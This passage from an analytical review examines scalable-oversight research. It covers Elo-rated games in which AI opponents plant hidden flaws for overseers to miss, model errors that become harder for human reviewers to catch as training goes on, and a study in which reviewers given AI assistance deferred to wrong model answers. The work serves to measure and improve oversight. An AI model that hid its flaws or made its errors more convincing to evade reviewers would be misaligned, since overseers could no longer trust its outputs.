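We can apply the same conversion to Wen and colleagues' human reviewers. If their ability stayed constant, training made the model's errors about 170 Elo points harder to catch in each reading experiment and about 135 points harder in programming. These figures are rough because they come from average catch rates and don't adjust for the reviewers' thresholds.

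An opponent's rating can also reflect abilities unrelated to how hard its errors are to spot. In the programming game, the opponent wins only if the hidden flaw works and the overseer misses it. More capable models had higher opponent ratings, but mainly because more of their flaws worked. Among working flaws, those from more capable models were no more likely to escape detection. An evaluator measuring how hard errors are to catch should therefore fit the formula only to programs with working flaws.

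Engels and colleagues compared each model's ratings as an overseer and as an opponent with its general capability, taken from a public chatbot ranking. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at beating a judge. In the programming game, opponents' ratings rose faster with capability than overseers' ratings did. Whether oversight gets harder as both sides improve therefore depends on the task.

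They also estimated how often oversight would succeed in a chain where each model, once trusted, supervises a stronger one. With a 400-point gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. A judge who guesses would be right in half of the debates, so 52% is hardly better than chance. The Elo formula also has no term for guessing, which makes it a poor fit for debate.

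No people played as overseers, so these estimates can't show how well humans would do. People could get ratings on the same scale by judging saved games or programs from the same opponents.

### Monitoring reviewers while the model changes

Suppose an organization's catch rate was 60% last year, and is still 60% this year with new reviewers and a new model. Its overseers may seem no better than before, but the full picture could be:

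| | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's reviewers | 60% | 40% |
| This year's reviewers | 77% | 60% |

Here the new reviewers are better but the new errors are harder to catch, so the changes cancel out. Ordinary monitoring would record only the two 60% figures. A catch rate can also fall when skill hasn't changed, as it did for Wen and colleagues' reviewers.

The organization can get the 77% figure by having the new reviewers judge saved outputs from the old model, which serve as anchor cases. It can get the 40% figure by giving the new model's outputs to reviewers it has already scored on the old ones. Under the Rasch model, either figure is enough to separate the change in skill from the change in difficulty. Having both also allows a test of the Rasch model, under which the new reviewers should be ahead by the same log-odds on old and new errors (0.8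 in this example). If their lead is larger on the old errors, they may have learned the old AI model's typical mistakes without getting better at catching errors in general.

Last year's reviewers may have improved since the organization scored them, so they should also judge some old outputs they haven't seen, mixed at random with the new model's outputs and without labels. Both sets should include correct answers as well as errors. Otherwise, the organization can't tell whether the new model's errors are harder to distinguish from its correct answers or the reviewers have become more willing to accept everything.

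The organization also has to decide which errors to compare. Comparing errors on questions that both models got wrong shows whether the new model's errors are more convincing. Comparing random samples of each model's errors shows whether the reviewers' work has become harder overall, which can also happen because the new model no longer makes the easy mistakes. If each figure in the table came from 100 verdicts spread over many different errors, the 20-point gap between old and new errors for last year's reviewers would have a standard error of about seven points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

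## People and AI judging the same 3,957 safety cases

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged cases that AI models had also judged. The people sometimes had an AI's help. With one kind of help, their overall accuracy barely changed, but they were right much less often on the cases the model got wrong.

### How the study worked

The cases came from eight datasets of tasks that someone overseeing AI might do. In Liar's Bench, people decide whether an AI's last message is deceptive. In SafeAgentBench, they decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. Other datasets ask them to answer factual questions or judge which of two chatbot replies a user preferred.

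Shi and colleagues considered more than forty datasets. They kept realistic, safety-related ones that they had permission to use and whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate. A screening model also had to score below 70% on a sample of 100 to 200 cases, so that there would be enough errors to study. They most often rejected datasets because models did too well on them. For example, accuracy was 95.8% on one test of spotting backdoors in code.

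Three people judged each case without help, three with one form of AI assistance and three with another, which makes 35,613 judgments. The most common answer among the three counted as the group's answer. The two forms of assistance were:

- **Top-N:** Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. They appeared in random order, without the model's confidence.
- **Subtasks:** Gemini split the case into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person, who could change anything.

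### Splitting accuracy by whether the model was right

Two numbers describe how people did relative to the model. The first, q0, is the share of cases people got right among those the model got wrong. The second, q1, is the share they got right among those the model also got right. If m is the model's accuracy, then:

people's overall accuracy = q0 × (1 − m) + q1 × m

Working alone, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of cases and Gemini on 63.4%.

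| | Model wrong (q0) | Model right (q1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76.2% | 62.5% |
| Top-N from Sonnet | 20.6% | 83.5% | 61.7% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 77.6% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89.1% | 64.5% |

For unassisted people and Sonnet, the formula gives 0.367 × 0.347 + 0.762 × 0.653, or about 62.5%. Top-N raised q1 by 7.3 points and lowered q0 by 16.1, which nearly canceled out in overall accuracy. Subtasks lowered q0 by almost as much but raised q1 by 11.5 points, so overall accuracy rose by two points.

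We can convert these figures into signal detection terms by treating q0 as the catch rate and 1 − q1 as the false-alarm rate. With Top-N, d′ falls from 0.37 to 0.15, so people became worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. With subtasks, d′ barely changes (0.41 to 0.45), and the fall in q0 looks more like a higher threshold for disagreeing with the model. The conversion is approximate because it pools very different tasks and someone can reject a wrong answer but choose another wrong one. The unassisted people also never saw the model's answers, so their "catches" are cases they got right when the model didn't.

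### A more accurate model would hide the loss

Suppose a later model is right 95% of the time, and q0 and q1 stay the same. Unassisted people would then score 0.367 × 0.05 + 0.762 × 0.95, or about 74%, and people with Top-N would score about 80%. Those scores would make assistance look like a clear success, even though assisted people would be right on only about 10 of every 50 cases the model got wrong, compared with about 18 for unassisted people.

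With these values of q0 and q1, Top-N raises overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 69% of the time. The 70% screening rule helped keep the model's average accuracy close to that point. If Shi and colleagues had used the datasets that were easy for models, the same change in people's behavior would probably have looked like an improvement.

In reality, q0 and q1 would change as the model improved. Its remaining errors would probably be harder for people too, and it would also get right some difficult cases that people get wrong. The example shows only that overall accuracy depends less and less on catching errors as the model improves.

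### Is assistance responsible for the fall?

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational because they collected the three conditions in separate studies and can't establish that people were randomly assigned to them. The assisted groups might have been less skilled to begin with, but less skilled people should do worse whether the model is right or wrong. The assisted groups did better where it was right, which suggests they moved towards the model's answers.

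Sonnet also tended to err on cases that people found hard. Unassisted people were right on 76% of the cases Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong. They hadn't seen Sonnet's answers, so deference can't explain this gap. The fall in q0 when people had help is evidence of deference, because the cases were the same and so equally hard with and without help. A low q0 alone is not, since it could reflect the difficulty of the cases.

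Scoring people in groups of three can exaggerate a change in individual accuracy. If each person's chance of being right on a yes/no case falls from 40% to 30%, the chance that a majority of three is right falls from 35% to 22%. However, Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored people individually and gave each dataset equal weight. On cases the model got wrong, accuracy fell by 12.6 points with Top-N and 10.8 with subtasks. On cases it got right, accuracy rose by 10.7 points with Top-N and 17.5 with subtasks.

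Doubtful reference answers are a more serious problem. Suppose 10% of the reference answers to a set of yes/no questions are wrong, the most the selection rules allowed, and a model is actually right 70% of the time. It will appear to be right 66% of the time, and about one in five of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the reference answers. People who come to agree with the model on those cases will seem to be missing errors. If assistance improved people's true accuracy on those cases by 7.3 points, as it did where Sonnet was right, this would explain only about 1.5 points of the 16-point fall.

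The problem could be larger in particular datasets. In Attune, the task is to pick which of two replies the original user preferred, but people in the study did not see the earlier conversation. On test cases, unassisted groups matched the user's choice 46% of the time, slightly below chance. On Liar's Bench, where the answer is yes or no, they were right 47% of the time. These two datasets account for over a third of the test cases that Sonnet got wrong, so part of the fall in q0 may come from people agreeing with Sonnet on questions they could not reliably answer on their own.

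q0 is also hard to compare between datasets because their answer formats differ. Random guessing will be right on half of the yes/no cases and almost none of the open questions. Each CulturalBench case requires four true-or-false judgments, so if all four must be correct, random guessing succeeds one time in 16. Comparing conditions on the same cases avoids most of this problem.

### Unsafe plans and other tasks

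The result for unsafe robot plans doesn't depend on Attune or Liar's Bench. Unassisted groups correctly refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while groups using Top-N refused 81.2% and groups using subtasks refused 84.9%. Wrong approvals therefore rose from about 10% without assistance to 19% with Top-N and 15% with subtasks. Assisted groups also judged safe plans more accurately, so some or all of the change could be because they were more willing to approve plans in general.

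Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, about 175 plans each, compared with 21 who had Top-N and 43 who had subtasks. If catch rates typically differ by eight points from person to person, chance variation in who took part would give the differences between these groups a standard error of about three points. The 8.5-point fall with Top-N is therefore hard to dismiss as chance, but the 4.8-point fall with subtasks could be.

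The effect of assistance on overall accuracy varied a lot between tasks. These are the groups' scores on test cases from five of the datasets:

| | Unassisted | Top-N | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference awareness (bias and fairness) | 38% | 69% | 72% |
| FACTS (questions that need research) | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Liar's Bench (deceptive messages) | 47% | 42% | 48% |
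| Attune (preferred replies) | 46% | 50% | 45% |

The large gains on difference awareness come from only 58 test cases. Sonnet alone scored 84% on them, so people would have done even better by copying its answers.

The fall on FACTS probably occurred because Sonnet could search the web when it answered by itself, but not when it assisted people. So some people probably received bad advice on questions counted as ones the model got right. To measure how people respond to wrong advice, an evaluator should split the cases by what the assistant actually showed each person.

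Shi and colleagues did this for part of the Top-N data. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so Sonnet's rationale may have persuaded them, or they may have independently found the same answer convincing.

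Even this doesn't show how often people gave up a correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. Measuring this requires each person to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which Shi and colleagues suggest trying in future work.

### Two mistakes that nearly changed the result

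An early version of the data made unassisted people look better than they were. Older judgments had no label for the type of assistance, so the software counted them as unassisted. As a result, some unassisted groups on FACTS had about seven members instead of three, and larger groups vote more accurately. If each person has an independent 70% chance of being right on a yes/no question, the majority vote is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 87% of the time in a group of seven. Shi and colleagues removed the older judgments.

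On CulturalBench, the software made the opposite mistake by discarding answers that weren't in exactly the expected format. This removed 26% of the unassisted answers but almost none from people using subtasks, whose interface controlled the format, and it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. Anyone comparing assisted and unassisted reviewers should check that both groups have the same number of votes per case and lose the same share of answers.

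### Fitting an ability and difficulty model

An item response model could make better use of these judgments than a majority vote. For each judgment, it could set:

log-odds of being right = θ − b + h

This is the Rasch model with an extra term, h, for the effect of assistance. For unassisted people h would be zero, and for each form of assistance it would have one value where the AI is right and another where it is wrong. Judging from the group scores, h for Top-N would be about +0.5 where Sonnet was right and −0.8 where it was wrong.

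All three conditions used the same cases, so we can separate difficulty from the effect of assistance. Skill is harder to separate, because nobody worked under two conditions in the same dataset. If nobody had changed conditions between datasets either, we could add 1 to the skill of everyone who used Top-N, subtract 1 from both values of h, and get the same predictions. The difference between the two values, about 1.3, would stay the same. So the evidence that assistance helped more where Sonnet was right doesn't depend on the groups being equally skilled, but the size of the harm where Sonnet was wrong does.

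To score individuals, the model could include two skills for each person, one for cases the AI gets right and one for cases it gets wrong, much as Riedl and Weidmann estimated separate abilities for working alone and with an AI. The scores would be rough because people made an average of 86 judgments each, often under more than one condition, and only about 30 of those were on cases Sonnet got wrong. Even if all 30 were under the same condition, a catch rate of 30% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. Shi and colleagues have not released the individual judgments, so other researchers can't yet try this.

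In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model with a term for how each answer was produced, and used it to compare overall accuracy. Their model would become the one above if it also included whether the AI was right and let the effect of assistance depend on that.

### Does assistance always reduce error catching?

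Xu and colleagues did not find a fall in q0. They collected 1,886 cases and offered people help on 191 where the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The help consisted of the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On the 122 cases kept for testing, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong. The interval for the second increase runs from −2.2 to +12.7 points, so that increase could be due to chance.

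Unassisted people in that study were wrong on four-fifths of the cases the AI got wrong, so they had less accuracy to lose than the people in Shi and colleagues' study. They could also use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made them more like the assisted group. Choosing cases where the AI was unsure also leaves out most of its confident errors, which may be more persuasive.

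People's accuracy also depends on what the AI shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared separate groups who checked AI-written sentences for factual errors with different kinds of help. On 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was unsure, showing people only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong.

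The benefit of showing evidence alone disappeared once people had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped significantly on the uncertain ones. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison as reviewers gain experience. (Rishub Jain led or co-led all three of these studies, so they are not fully independent.)

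### Using human and AI answers together

People can be valuable reviewers even if they are less accurate than the model. On seven of the eight datasets in Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted people were right on more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini was, although Gemini was more accurate overall. If someone could always tell whether to believe the people or Sonnet, the combination would be right on 78.0% of cases with unassisted people but only about 72% with Top-N, because the people and Sonnet would more often be wrong on the same cases.

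In practice, it is hard to know whom to believe. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

Other research has found similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update, covers 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI. It found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the two, although only 171 of its 1,955 results allow the second comparison.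 AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by people.

People can improve on their own accuracy by copying a better model, so an improvement over the model is more informative. In that case, people must have been right on at least this share of the model's errors:

minimum q0 = (team accuracy − model accuracy) / (1 − model accuracy)

In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, people classified photographs of birds. The AI scored 73% alone, people alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. Even if people with the AI accepted all of its correct answers, they must have been right on at least 17 of every 27 cases it got wrong, or 63%. The same experiment also tested people on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI again scored 73%, but people with the AI scored 69%. They could have reached that score with any q0, the share of the AI's wrong cases that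 they got right, from zero to 100%.

The 63% still doesn't show that people noticed the AI's mistakes, because they may have already known the right answers, as participants may have in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment.
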